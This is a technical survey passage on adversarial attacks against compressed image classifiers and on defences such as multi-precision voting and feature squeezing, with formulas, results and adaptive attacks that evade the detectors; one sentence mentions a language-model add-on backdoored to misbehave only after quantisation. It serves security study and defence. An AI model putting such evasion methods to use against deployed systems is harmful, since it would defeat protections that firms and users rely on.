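Hao and colleagues built an attack called DIVA that looks for images on which a full-size model is right and its compressed copy is wrong. The idea comes from differential testing, in which programmers feed the same input to two programs that should behave identically and look for differences. Let $p_F(y \mid x)$ and $p_C(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the full-size model and the copy give to the correct class $y$. DIVA searches for the change $\delta$ that maximises

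$$p_F(y \mid x+\delta) - c \cdot p_C(y \mid x+\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

With $c = 1$, an image that fools both models completely or fools neither scores about 0, while an image that fools only the copy can score close to 1. Raising $c$ puts more weight on fooling the copy relative to not fooling the original. The attack is otherwise PGD, with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value.

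In one example, the original ResNet50 still recognised an altered photograph of a pineapple, with a probability of 76.1%, but the 8-bit copy classified it as a "cairn", a man-made pile of stones, with a probability of 79.2%.

Hao and colleagues tested 8-bit copies of three ImageNet classifiers on 3,000 photographs that all the models classified correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the copy was wrong and the original was right. With access to both models, DIVA succeeded on 92.3% to 97% of images, compared with 30.2% to 50.9% for PGD aimed at the copy. When the original's answer was ignored, DIVA fooled the copies almost as often as PGD did. The rates for ResNet50's copy were 97.0% for DIVA and 98.7% for PGD, and the largest gap for any network was 3.6 percentage points.

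PGD fooled ResNet50's copy on 98.7% of images. On about 40.8% of images it fooled the copy but not the original, so it fooled both on about 57.9%. That is a transfer rate of 59%, well below the rates near 100% that Rehman and Shafique measured for copies that also inherited the original's weights. Inherited weights therefore don't guarantee almost complete transfer. Telling 1,000 kinds of photograph apart may leave more images close to a decision boundary than their four-way task did, which could explain the lower rate.

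On pruned copies, DIVA succeeded on 98% to 100% of images, and PGD came much closer to matching it than on the quantised copies. Hao and colleagues suggest that this is because pruning had changed the models more. The pruned copies already disagreed with their originals on 17.1% to 33.5% of clean images.

### Attacking without the original model

Hao and colleagues also tested DIVA for an attacker who has only the phone copy and needs a surrogate for the original. The attacker reads the copy's weights and scaling factors from the device, sets up a 32-bit network with the same architecture, and trains it by distillation with the low-precision copy as the teacher. Hao and colleagues used 12,811 training images for this, none of which they had used to fine-tune the original.

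An attacker who can inspect neither the original model nor its quantised copy needs a surrogate for each. The attacker distils a 32-bit network from the copy's outputs to replace the original, quantises that network to replace the copy, and runs DIVA on the pair.

| Attack | What the attacker can inspect | Models used to make the examples | Success on 8-bit copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVA | Both models | The original and the copy | 92.3–97% |
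| DIVA | Only the copy | A surrogate original and the copy | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA | Neither | A surrogate original and a surrogate copy | 30.3–77.2% |
| PGD | Only the copy | The copy | 30.2–50.9% |

The results with surrogates may overstate how well the attacks work. Hao and colleagues made their originals by fine-tuning public ImageNet models, and where possible they also started the surrogates from public ImageNet weights. A surrogate may therefore have started with much the same weights as the hidden original. An attacker would not have this advantage against a firm that trains its model privately, although the copy's own weights are also a good starting point.

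*Breaking TinyML* (2026) also attacks 8-bit hardware through surrogates, using a one-time set of 50,000 queries, but does not try to avoid fooling the full-size model. It reports that its examples transfer equally well to the hardware and to full-precision models, but then, in a comparison with other attacks, that they work less well on full-precision models. A firm could notice any examples that fool both by running the images through its original model.

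### What a check on the original misses

Suppose a customer reports that a phone mislabelled a photograph. If the photograph is a DIVA example, engineers who run it through the full-size model will get the right label and may conclude that nobody attacked the phone. To reproduce the error, they need the exact version of the model on that phone, which may be one of thousands.

A case study of face recognition suggests that the usual accuracy figures are a poor guide to this risk. A face recogniser for 150 people scored 99.4% at full precision and 99.0% at 8 bits, yet on 98% of the images tested, DIVA fooled the 8-bit version but not the full-precision one. Hao and colleagues ran the 8-bit version on the kind of processor found in phones. It was harder for the attacker to control which wrong identity the model chose. In a trial on ten people, the attacker could steer the error towards an average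 of only 8.3 of the 150 identities.

One defence is to run each suspicious image on both versions and compare the answers. A successful DIVA example makes the versions give different answers, so this check would catch it. But it would also flag the 6% to 8% of clean images on which the quantised models and their originals give different answers. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, there would be at least 60 false alarms for every attack caught. An attacker who expected the check could also evade it by fooling both versions, which PGD often does even though it isn't designed to.

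Before a firm releases a compressed copy of a model, it can search for inputs on which the copy and the original give different answers. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) presents a tool for this, DFLARE. The tool can also help the firm choose between copies with nearly equal accuracy, because it indicates how likely each one is to differ from the original.

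Adversarial training made DIVA much less effective. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, PGD fooled the copy but not the original on 10.5% of images, and DIVA with $c = 5$ did so on 12.8%. Setting $c$ to 1.5 increased DIVA's lead over PGD to about ten percentage points. The copy was still easy to fool, with an accuracy of about 22% under both attacks. Most of the copy's errors were therefore shared by the original, which helps a firm notice an attack but does little to protect the phone's user.

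All these differences arise by accident, but a malicious supplier can also plant them by training a model to misbehave only after a customer quantises it. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) did this with image classifiers in *Qu-ANTI-zation*. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) did it with an add-on for a language model that passed checks at full precision.

### Making several versions vote

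As a defence, Bernhard and colleagues combined their full-precision network with four networks whose weights and activations had 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. The system answers only if at least $m$ of the five networks predict the same class, and otherwise refuses. They chose $m = 4$ for CIFAR-10 and $m = 5$ for SVHN, as a compromise between answering clean images and refusing adversarial ones.

With these settings, the system answered 87% of clean images on both datasets. It was right on 90% of the CIFAR-10 images it answered, so it correctly classified about 78% of all clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 89% for the full-precision network alone. On SVHN, it correctly classified about 85% of clean images, compared with 96% for the full-precision network.

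Bernhard and colleagues measured protection by "defence accuracy", the share of adversarial examples that the system either refuses or classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, defence accuracy was 0.60 against Carlini and Wagner examples made on the full-precision network. Of every 100 such examples, the system refused 46, classified 14 correctly and misclassified 40. Against BIM examples, defence accuracy was 0.44.

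On SVHN, defence accuracy was 0.8 or higher against BIM, SPSA and the Carlini and Wagner attack, but nearly all of that came from refusals. The system answered only 15% of the Carlini and Wagner examples, and got almost all of those wrong. Refusing is reasonable if a person can look at the image instead, but less useful in a camera that has to raise an alarm on its own, because an attacker may be content with no answer.

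The vote can also do worse than one of its members. On CIFAR-10, the fully 1-bit network was about as accurate as the whole system on clean images, but on the transferred BIM examples it scored 64% and the system scored 44%, even with refusals counted as successes. The other four networks outvote the 1-bit network when they agree on a wrong class.

### Attacking the whole vote

Bernhard and colleagues made their adversarial examples on one network at a time. They assumed an attacker who knows the architecture but not how the device implements it, and they accepted that the defence is useless against someone who knows those details. This is a serious limitation under Kerckhoffs' principle.

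An attacker who knows all five networks can attack them together. He or she picks a wrong class $t$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} J(\theta_k, x+\delta, t)$$

This is an ensemble attack that uses the defence's networks as the source models. The sum stays high while any network gives $t$ a low probability, so the attack keeps changing the image until enough of them predict $t$. The straight-through estimator supplies gradients for the rounded networks. Forcing a refusal is easier, because it takes only two disagreeing networks on CIFAR-10 and one on SVHN.

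Bernhard and colleagues hoped that the networks' nearly perpendicular gradients would protect the vote, but a joint attack can follow all of them at once. Suppose the five gradients have the same norm $G$ and are exactly at right angles. Their sum has norm $\sqrt{5}\,G$, so a step of $L_2$ size $e$ along it moves each network's loss by

$$\frac{e\,G^2}{\sqrt{5}\,G} = \frac{e\,G}{\sqrt{5}}$$

A step aimed at one network moves that network's loss by $eG$, so the joint attack needs about 2.2 times the distortion. The direct Carlini and Wagner attack on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network needed an average $L_2$ distortion of 0.58, so the joint attack would need about 1.3. The BIM limit of 0.03 per pixel value allows an $L_2$ distortion of up to 1.66. This estimate is rough, because the 1-bit network needs larger changes than the others and making several networks agree on one wrong class is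 harder than causing any error. But it suggests that the joint attack needs less distortion than the BIM limit allows.

The nearest experimental test is *EMPIR*, in which Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) tested a similar defence. They took a majority vote among one full-precision network and two low-precision ones, without refusing any inputs. They trained the networks from different random starting weights so that their errors would differ. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across four attacks rose from 11.6% to 26.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74.5% to 72.6%. Their attack used gradients from the ensemble, but at each step it averaged them only over the networks that had voted for the winning class.

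*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) retested the vote with a simple joint attack that ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' class probabilities. Accuracy fell to 1.5% when each pixel value could change by at most 0.031. Sen and colleagues had reported about 13.5% under PGD with a limit of 0.1, more than three times as large. A better loss was possible, since two wrong votes out of three are enough and averaging also optimises for fooling the third network.

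The same study broke two ensembles of full-precision networks whose designers had trained them to make different errors. One ensemble's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 48% to 0%, and the other's fell from 57% to under 5%. None of the ensembles in these tests could refuse to answer. The study leaves as an exercise whether the second ensemble would be more robust if it answered only when all its members agreed, which is close to the rule Bernhard and colleagues used on SVHN. Requiring agreement makes a wrong answer harder to force, so the 1.5% doesn't apply directly to their system. But that result is still strong evidence that mixing precisions does little to stop someone who attacks all the networks together.

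### Pruning to reduce transfer

A firm could instead compress its model in a way that breaks the link with the original. O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, choose which weights to remove by looking at adversarial examples. They make PGD examples from the training images and compute, for each weight $\theta_n$, the score

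$$s(\theta_n) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{\partial L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{adv}}, y)}{\partial \theta_n}$$

They set the weights with the lowest scores to zero and fine-tune the rest. A low score means that increasing the weight would increase the loss on the adversarial examples.

The method worked well against transferred examples. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10, keeping between 1/2 and 1/32 of the weights. When they ranked the weights across the whole network, the pruned copy's accuracy on PGD examples made on the original was never far below its accuracy on clean test images. With ordinary pruning at low compression, such examples still fooled the pruned copy, which is consistent with Vora and colleagues' findings for filter pruning.

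It is less clear that the scoring rule causes the resistance to transfer. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-\theta_n$ times its gradient, so the effect depends on the weight's sign as well as the gradient. Removing a weight of −0.5 with a gradient of 2 would raise the loss by about 1, the opposite of the intended effect. The method also removes many large weights, which disrupts the network more than ordinary pruning does, and 40 rounds of fine-tuning then repair it. Random pruning, which doesn't use adversarial examples, also resisted transfer well at low compression. Both results fit the earlier evidence that a copy shares fewer adversarial examples with its original when it keeps less of the original's weights.

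The transfer test was also easy. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues made the transferred examples the same way they made the examples for scoring the weights, by running PGD on the unpruned network with training images. The result therefore shows resistance to largely familiar attacks. Examples made from new images would be a fairer test.

They attacked the pruned networks directly, and PGD succeeded often enough that they don't consider any of their pruning methods a defence. They did not try a stronger transfer attack, in which someone who has the original network and knows the pruning method prunes a copy in the same way, makes adversarial examples on it, and sees whether those fool the firm's version.

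## Setting up feature squeezing to detect adversarial examples

A firm can also screen images for adversarial examples without changing its model. Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed a way to do this in *Feature Squeezing*, released in 2017 and published in 2018. They reasoned that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the extra detail gives attackers more opportunities to create adversarial examples. If removing some of the detail changes the model's prediction a lot, the image is probably adversarial.

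### The procedure

1. Choose one or more squeezers, which are operations that simplify an image.
2. Run the model on the original image and on each squeezed version, and record the class probabilities.
3. For each squeezed version, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original's. This sum is the $L_1$ distance.
4. Take the largest distance as the image's score.
5. Flag the image if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise accept the prediction.

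With $p(x)$ for the probabilities and $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ for the squeezers, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \max_j \|p(x) - p(s_j(x))\|_1$$

The score runs from 0, when squeezing leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, to 2, when it moves the model from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another. Half the score is the total probability that moved between classes.

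Suppose a three-class model outputs (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for an image and (0.85, 0.12, 0.03) for its squeezed version. The score is 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.10. For a second image, the outputs are (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), so the score is 0.65 + 0.61 + 0.04 = 1.30.

Whether these scores trigger an alarm depends on the threshold. An early version of the detector, described in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017), also compared the squeezed images with each other. Its MNIST threshold of 0.3076 would flag only the second image. The published detector has an MNIST threshold of 0.0029, which would flag both images. Its thresholds for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 1.1402 and 1.2128, would flag only the second.

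The thresholds differ so much because the defender sets each one so that at most 5% of clean images exceed it. The MNIST classifier is over 99% confident on average and squeezing hardly affects its predictions, so a shift of 0.15 percentage points of probability is already unusual. Predictions on colour photographs are less stable. A compressed copy of a model may also react to squeezing differently from the original, so it needs its own threshold.

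Setting the threshold this way requires no adversarial examples and no training. Detection does take extra computation, because the published detector runs the model three times per image on MNIST and four times on the colour datasets.

A detector with a high threshold can miss adversarial examples even when squeezing corrects the model's prediction. Suppose the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.55 and the right class 0.45, and after squeezing it gives the right class 1. The prediction is now correct, but the score is 1.10, just below the CIFAR-10 threshold.

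### Which squeezer suits which attack

Reducing the colour depth removes small changes spread over many pixels, which are typical of $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks. The squeezer rounds each pixel value to one of a few evenly spaced levels, using the DoReFa-Net rule that Bernhard and colleagues used for activations. With 1 bit, every pixel becomes 0 or 1, with a cut-off at 0.5. A change of 0.30 then has no effect on any pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80, and most pixels in a picture of a digit are nearly black or nearly white. On MNIST, this squeezer raised accuracy on Carlini and Wagner's $L_\infty$ examples from 0% to 100%. Against their $L_0$ attack, accuracy stayed at 0%, because a pixel the attacker turned from black to white stays white after rounding.

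Median smoothing is well suited to defending against $L_0$ attacks. It replaces each pixel with the median of a small window of pixels. If eight pixels in a 3-by-3 window have the value 0.1 and an attacker sets the ninth to 1, the median is still 0.1. The mean would rise to 0.2, so mean smoothing would spread the attacker's change to the neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, a 2-by-2 median filter raised accuracy on the $L_0$ examples from 0% to at least 85%.

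Non-local means searches a wider area for patches that resemble the one around a pixel and averages them, which tends to cancel out random noise and preserves edges. The setting "13-3-2" means a 13-by-13 search area, 3-by-3 patches and a filter strength of 2. With a similar setting, this squeezer restored the correct class for 84% to 88% of Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ examples on CIFAR-10, but for only 11% of their $L_0$ examples.

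A squeezer must also leave clean images recognisable to the model. Reducing CIFAR-10 images to 1 bit per colour channel leaves only eight colours, and the model's predictions on clean images change so much that the threshold has to be 1.9997 out of a possible 2. The detector then catches 1.3% of adversarial examples.

Classifying only the squeezed image would create a new weakness. An attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, so that a person sees plain grey, and the 1-bit squeezer would turn the image into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Comparing the model's predictions on the original and squeezed images should expose this trick, because one image is a grey square and the other is a digit.

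### Results against static attackers

*Feature Squeezing* used three classifiers in its main experiments: a seven-layer network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10, and, for ImageNet, a MobileNet, which is designed for phones. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, the three Carlini and Wagner attacks, and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels. Each targeted attack was run twice, once aiming for the next class in the list and once for the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. The experiments left out DeepFool on MNIST because the resulting images were unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet because it needed too much memory.

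All of these attackers were static, so the results don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker trying to evade it. The researchers tuned the attacks to produce confident errors, because a system could easily reject low-confidence ones.

Without squeezing, the classifiers' accuracies on clean images were 99.4% on MNIST, 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 69.7% on ImageNet. The table shows how much each squeezer lowers these accuracies, and what share of the successful adversarial examples the detector catches when it uses that squeezer.

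| Dataset | Squeezer | Accuracy on squeezed clean images | Threshold | Adversarial examples detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit | 99.3% | 0.0005 | 90.3% |
| MNIST | Median, 2×2 | 99.3% | 0.0029 | 86.8% |
| MNIST | Both of these | – | 0.0029 | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits | 94.6% | 0.3301 | 30.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 93.1% | 0.7930 | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-local means, 11-3-4 | 91.2% | 0.7537 | 55.1% |
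| CIFAR-10 | Median, 2×2 | 89.3% | 1.1296 | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, median 2×2, non-local means 13-3-2 | – | 1.1402 | 84.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits | 69.4% | 0.3528 | 60.6% |
| ImageNet | Non-local means, 11-3-4 | 65.4% | 1.0387 | 74.7% |
| ImageNet | Median, 2×2 | 65.4% | 1.1472 | 81.6% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, median 2×2, non-local means 11-3-4 | – | 1.2128 | 85.9% |

The detector can keep the model's prediction on the original image, so it can avoid the losses in the accuracy column. But it raises false alarms on clean images, at rates of 4.0% on MNIST, 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and 8.3% on ImageNet.

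Combining squeezers clearly helped on MNIST, where the 1-bit squeezer and the median filter catch different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the combination detected only one percentage point more than the median filter alone and needed twice as many runs of the model. The main reason to combine squeezers is that a defender can't know in advance which attack to expect. However, a combination can do worse than a single squeezer on a particular attack, because the largest distance on a clean image comes from whichever squeezer damages that image most, which can raise the threshold.

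The rates differ widely between attacks, which the overall rates don't show. Where the next table gives two figures, the first is for attacks targeting the next class and the second is for attacks targeting the least likely class.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
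| Carlini and Wagner, $L_2$ | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, $L_0$ | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | – |

Each figure comes from about 50 examples, so the 55% for BIM on CIFAR-10 is uncertain by about 15 points either way. Even so, the detector clearly did worst against the two simplest attacks on the colour datasets. An average over a different mix of attacks could be much lower than 84.5%.

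The detection rates also depend on how many false alarms the defender accepts. The researchers tested stricter thresholds when they compared their detector with MagNet, whose filter is a network trained to reconstruct clean images. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% on MNIST, feature squeezing detected 78.8% of successful adversarial examples and MagNet detected 95.6%. At 1.3% on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 61.9% and MagNet detected 50.5%.

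The 1-bit squeezer can also be combined with adversarial training. On MNIST, under PGD with each pixel allowed to change by 0.4, more than the 0.3 used in training, the adversarially trained model was right 14.8% of the time, an ordinary model with the squeezer 87.6%, and the combination 94.2%. The comparison favours the squeezer, because the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained model but ignored the squeezer.

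### Why the smallest changes are the easiest to undo

Between the first and final versions of the paper, the same researchers tested the Carlini and Wagner attacks separately in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017). They used only the 2-by-2 median filter, on 1,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Targeted attacks succeeded nearly every time before smoothing, but fewer than 6% of the smoothed examples still produced the attacker's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the model classified only 66% to 71% of the smoothed examples correctly, and smoothing lowered its accuracy on clean images from 78.3% to 73.0%.

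As a detector, the filter caught 99.3% of the MNIST adversarial examples with 1.7% false positives, and 95.3% of the CIFAR-10 adversarial examples with 20.3% false positives. Xu and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 false positives to their model, which had modest accuracy and gave unstable predictions on clean images. They chose the detection thresholds using adversarial examples from the attacks they were testing, an advantage a real defender would not have.

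They point out that squeezing works so well partly because the Carlini and Wagner attacks change an image as little as possible. Filtering the image or rounding the model's weights can easily put such an example back on the correct side of the decision boundary, which is why minimal examples also transfer badly to a compressed copy of the model. High detection rates against minimal-distortion attacks are therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

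*Feature Squeezing* similarly attributes the poor results against FGSM and BIM to the larger changes these attacks make. That explanation fits FGSM, whose average $L_2$ distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.86, but not BIM, which had an $L_2$ distortion of 0.37 and changed no pixel by more than about 0.008. The detector caught at least 98% of the Carlini and Wagner $L_\infty$ examples, even though their distortion was larger than BIM's by both measures.

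A better explanation may be how far the change exceeds the minimum needed to cause the error. BIM is untargeted, so it needs only a small change to reach the easiest wrong class and can use the rest of the allowed change to move further past the boundary. A targeted attack uses more distortion just to reach its chosen class. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were the only untargeted attacks in these experiments, and they had the three lowest detection rates on both colour datasets. But being untargeted isn't enough by itself to make examples resist squeezing, since the median filter restored about as many untargeted as targeted Carlini and Wagner examples in the separate test.

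### Independent tests

The detector did much worse when other researchers tested it on colour images. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues compared eight detectors on four datasets, again with static attackers. They trained their own classifiers and used squeezers much like the original ones. With a false positive rate of about 5%, feature squeezing detected an average of 94.6% of white-box adversarial examples on MNIST, 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.1% on SVHN and 28.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

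Much of the drop on CIFAR-10 comes from stronger attacks. As the $L_2$ limit for PGD rose from 0.25 to 0.5, detection fell from 73.6% to 45.4%. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, detection was 8.2%, and with 16/255 it was 0.2%. The detector flagged about 5% of clean images, so it was less likely to flag the 16/255 images than clean ones. This is probably because the model was just as sure of the wrong class after squeezing as before, which gives a score close to zero.

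An attacker can get past the detector without building the squeezers into the attack. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) showed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running standard attacks at higher strength, with little visible distortion. Higher strength did not always work on MNIST, however. When Aldahdooh and colleagues let PGD change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, feature squeezing still detected 95.2% of the examples.

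Small changes did not guarantee detection either. DeepFool stops soon after crossing the decision boundary, yet the detector caught only 39.2% of its CIFAR-10 examples. The model may have misclassified some of them with low confidence, and such examples can score below the threshold even if squeezing restores the correct class. Low confidence can't fully explain the result, because the detector caught 84.2% of the examples from HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the predicted class and also ends near the boundary.

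Differences between the classifiers may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Aldahdooh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was 89.1% accurate on clean images, compared with 94.8% for the original study's model. If its predictions were also less stable under squeezing, keeping false positives to 5% would have required a higher threshold.

The most relevant test for a firm worried about transferred examples used adversarial examples made on surrogate models. Feature squeezing detected 95.1% of them on MNIST, 44.5% on CIFAR-10, 33.4% on SVHN and 24.9% on Tiny ImageNet, close to the rates for examples made directly on the target model.

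The next table compares the five detectors that, like feature squeezing, learn only from clean data. Each entry gives the average detection rate for white-box attacks, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

| Detector | What it checks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Change in prediction after squeezing | 94.6% (5.3%) | 43.9% (5.1%) | 35.1% (5.1%) | 28.6% (5.3%) |
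| MagNet | Error when a trained network reconstructs the image | 78.7% (0.2%) | 10.1% (0.8%) | 40.4% (0.5%) | 1.2% (0.9%) |
| DNR | Confidence of extra classifiers that use several layers | 67.2% (10.0%) | 27.2% (10.0%) | 34.5% (10.0%) | – |
| SFAD | Confidence, uncertainty and agreement of extra classifiers | 90.0% (10.8%) | 51.7% (10.9%) | 49.8% (11.0%) | 35.5% (16.4%) |
| NIC | Unusual activations within and between layers | 99.8% (10.1%) | 78.7% (10.1%) | 85.7% (10.0%) | 100% (10.1%) |

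The detectors' false-positive rates differ too much to rank them fairly. NIC looks best, but it flagged twice as many clean images as feature squeezing and needed the most resources to train and run. Its score of exactly 100% on every Tiny ImageNet attack is also worth checking, since no other detector came close. SFAD is the reviewers' own method, so this was not an independent test of it. MagNet's figures cover only its detector, not its second stage, which tries to repair images.

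### The likeness to quantised activations

Colour-depth reduction uses the same rounding rule as quantised activations, so both make nearby values identical before they reach the next layer. Feature squeezing rounds once, on the pixels, while a network with quantised activations rounds between its layers.

Both operations are limited because rounding removes some of an attacker's changes but enlarges others. The 1-bit squeezer avoids this problem on MNIST because so few pixels lie near its cut-off. On CIFAR-10, the 5-bit squeezer restored the correct class for only 12% to 19% of Carlini and Wagner's $L_\infty$ examples.

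The detector has an advantage because it compares a rounded version with an unrounded one. A quantised network produces only one prediction, so there is no alarm even if rounding changes the outcome. To compare predictions, the firm would have to run the full-size model as well and accept false alarms on clean images where the two versions disagree.

SafetyNet, another detector in the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, quantises the activations of a late layer and trains a classifier to recognise the patterns that adversarial examples produce in the quantised activations. Unlike feature squeezing, it needs adversarial examples for training, so it may miss types of attack that were absent from its training data.

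Ordinary 8-bit quantisation is much finer than the 1- to 5-bit squeezers that worked in these experiments. A firm should therefore not expect an 8-bit copy of its model to filter out adversarial changes the way a 1-bit squeezer does on handwritten digits.

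## Attacking feature squeezing with knowledge of it

An attacker who knows about the detector needs an image that the model misclassifies and whose class probabilities barely change after squeezing. In 2017, within months of the defence's first release, He and colleagues searched for such images. Their attacker knew the model, its weights and the squeezers. They drew 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the model misclassified, and attacked the rest with an untargeted version of the Carlini and Wagner $L_2$ attack. They attacked each squeezer separately, then the detector that combines them.

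The attacks succeeded on every image in nearly every test. Even with only 100 images, a perfect result means the true success rate is very probably above 96%. The average distortions are less certain, because He and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

### Colour-depth reduction

Because rounding has a gradient of zero, He and colleagues ran the optimiser on the model without the squeezer. After each step they squeezed the intermediate image and checked whether the model misclassified the result. They repeated the search from several random starting points near the original image and kept the successful example with the least distortion.

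At 3 bits, a pixel has eight possible levels, about 36 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. A value of 85 rounds down to 73 and a value of 93 rounds up to 109, so a change of 8 becomes a change of about 36. A change from 70 to 78 disappears, because both values round to 73. The attack can succeed if it moves enough pixels across a rounding cut-off, and it has many chances to do so because it tries many intermediate images.

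On CIFAR-10 at 3 bits, the average $L_2$ distortion was 0.945, compared with 0.214 for the undefended model. A distortion of 0.945 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values changes each value by about 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

On MNIST at 1 bit, the average L2 distortion rose from 1.38 to 3.86. A black pixel has to pass the halfway point before it turns white, so 3.86 is roughly the distortion needed to flip 60 black pixels out of 784. With 2 bits the average was only 1.69, and the attack failed on 1% of images. With 3 to 7 bits it was between 1.33 and 1.44, about the same as with no squeezer.

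He and colleagues also tried a more systematic search. They described each pixel by a set of probabilities, one for each permitted level, and drew a squeezed image from these probabilities at every step. Gumbel-Softmax passes gradients through the random draw, so the optimiser can adjust the probabilities. The search also succeeded on every image, but the average distortion was 7.49 on MNIST at 1 bit and 2.32 on CIFAR-10 at 3 bits. The images it produces contain only permitted levels, and rounding a clean CIFAR-10 image to 3 bits already changes it by 2.27.

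### Median smoothing

A median filter has a usable gradient because each output pixel equals one of the pixels in its window. A small change to that pixel changes the output by the same amount, while small changes to the others have no effect. He et al. built the filter into the model and ran the attack on the combination.

Smoothing gave no protection on average. With a 2-by-2 filter on CIFAR-10, the attack needed a distortion of 0.205, compared with 0.214 without the filter. With a 3-by-3 filter on MNIST, it needed 1.29, compared with 1.38. A 5-by-5 filter reduced the required distortion to 0.612, probably because such heavy smoothing leaves many digits close to being misclassified before the attack.

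### The combined detector

Against the combined detector, He and colleagues ran two copies of the model side by side, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and gave their gradients equal weight. With $m$ for the median filter and $J$ for a penalty that falls as the model's error grows, this amounts to minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\left[J(F(x'), y) + J(F(m(x')), y)\right]$$

They again left the rounded version out of the gradients but included it when calculating the detector's score. They kept only examples that scored below 0.3076, the threshold in the early version of the defence.

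On MNIST, with 1-bit colour and a 2-by-2 filter, the attack turned every image into an example that the model misclassified and the detector accepted. The average distortion was 4.76, 23% more than for the 1-bit squeezer alone. On CIFAR-10, with 3-bit colour and the same filter, the average distortion was 0.601. The detector gives more suspicious images higher scores, but these examples averaged 0.168, while the clean images averaged 0.225.

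On CIFAR-10, fooling the whole detector took a distortion of 0.601, but fooling its colour-depth squeezer alone took 0.945. The whole detector can't really be easier to fool than one of its parts. If the wrong class leads the right one by more than 0.3076 in probability, and the detector's score is below 0.3076, squeezing can't put the right class back ahead of the wrong one. Any such example therefore also fools the colour-depth squeezer alone.

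So the 0.945 must be higher than necessary. The first search missed examples that the second one found, perhaps because changes that survive smoothing also tend to survive rounding. Any distortion an attack achieves is an upper bound on what an attacker needs. If He and colleagues had tried only the Gumbel-Softmax method, they would have reported that 1-bit colour raises the required distortion on MNIST to 7.49, about twice the 3.86 that the cruder method achieved.

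### Other combinations of defences

To test whether several weak defences make a strong one, He et al. also attacked two other combinations. The first, by Abbasi and Gagné, combines one generalist network, which recognises all the classes, with two specialist networks for each class. One specialist learns the classes that the class is most often confused with under attack, and the other learns the remaining classes. For the ten digits, that makes 21 networks. The system is fully confident only if the generalist and every specialist that covers the predicted class agree, so a defender can reject inputs on which they disagree.

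The attack picked a wrong digit at random and added up the losses of all the networks that could output it. It found an adversarial example for every image, and each one got the unanimous vote that gives the system its highest confidence. The average distortion was 2.50, which He and colleagues describe as 81.2% more than for a single classifier. That percentage matches a baseline of 1.38, the distortion from their untargeted attack on an undefended model. Targeted attacks need more distortion than untargeted ones, so some of the increase probably isn't due to the defence.

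The other combination consisted of three detectors that different groups had designed separately, and it flagged an image if any of them did. Two were networks trained to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, one using the pixels and the other using the classifier's inner layers. The third measured how unusual the activations in the last hidden layer were.

To attack the classifier and detectors together, He and colleagues treated "adversarial" as an extra class. Let $F(x)_i$ be the classifier's logits for its $N$ classes, and let $D(x)$ be the highest detector output, which is positive when a detector raises an alarm. The extra class has the logit

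$$G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x)+1)\cdot \max_i F(x)_i$$

If the largest ordinary logit is 8 and $D(x)$ is 0.2, the extra logit is 9.6 and the prediction is "adversarial". If $D(x)$ is −0.5, the extra logit is 4 and the ordinary prediction is unchanged. A standard attack that aims for any wrong class except the extra one then fools both the classifier and all three detectors. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

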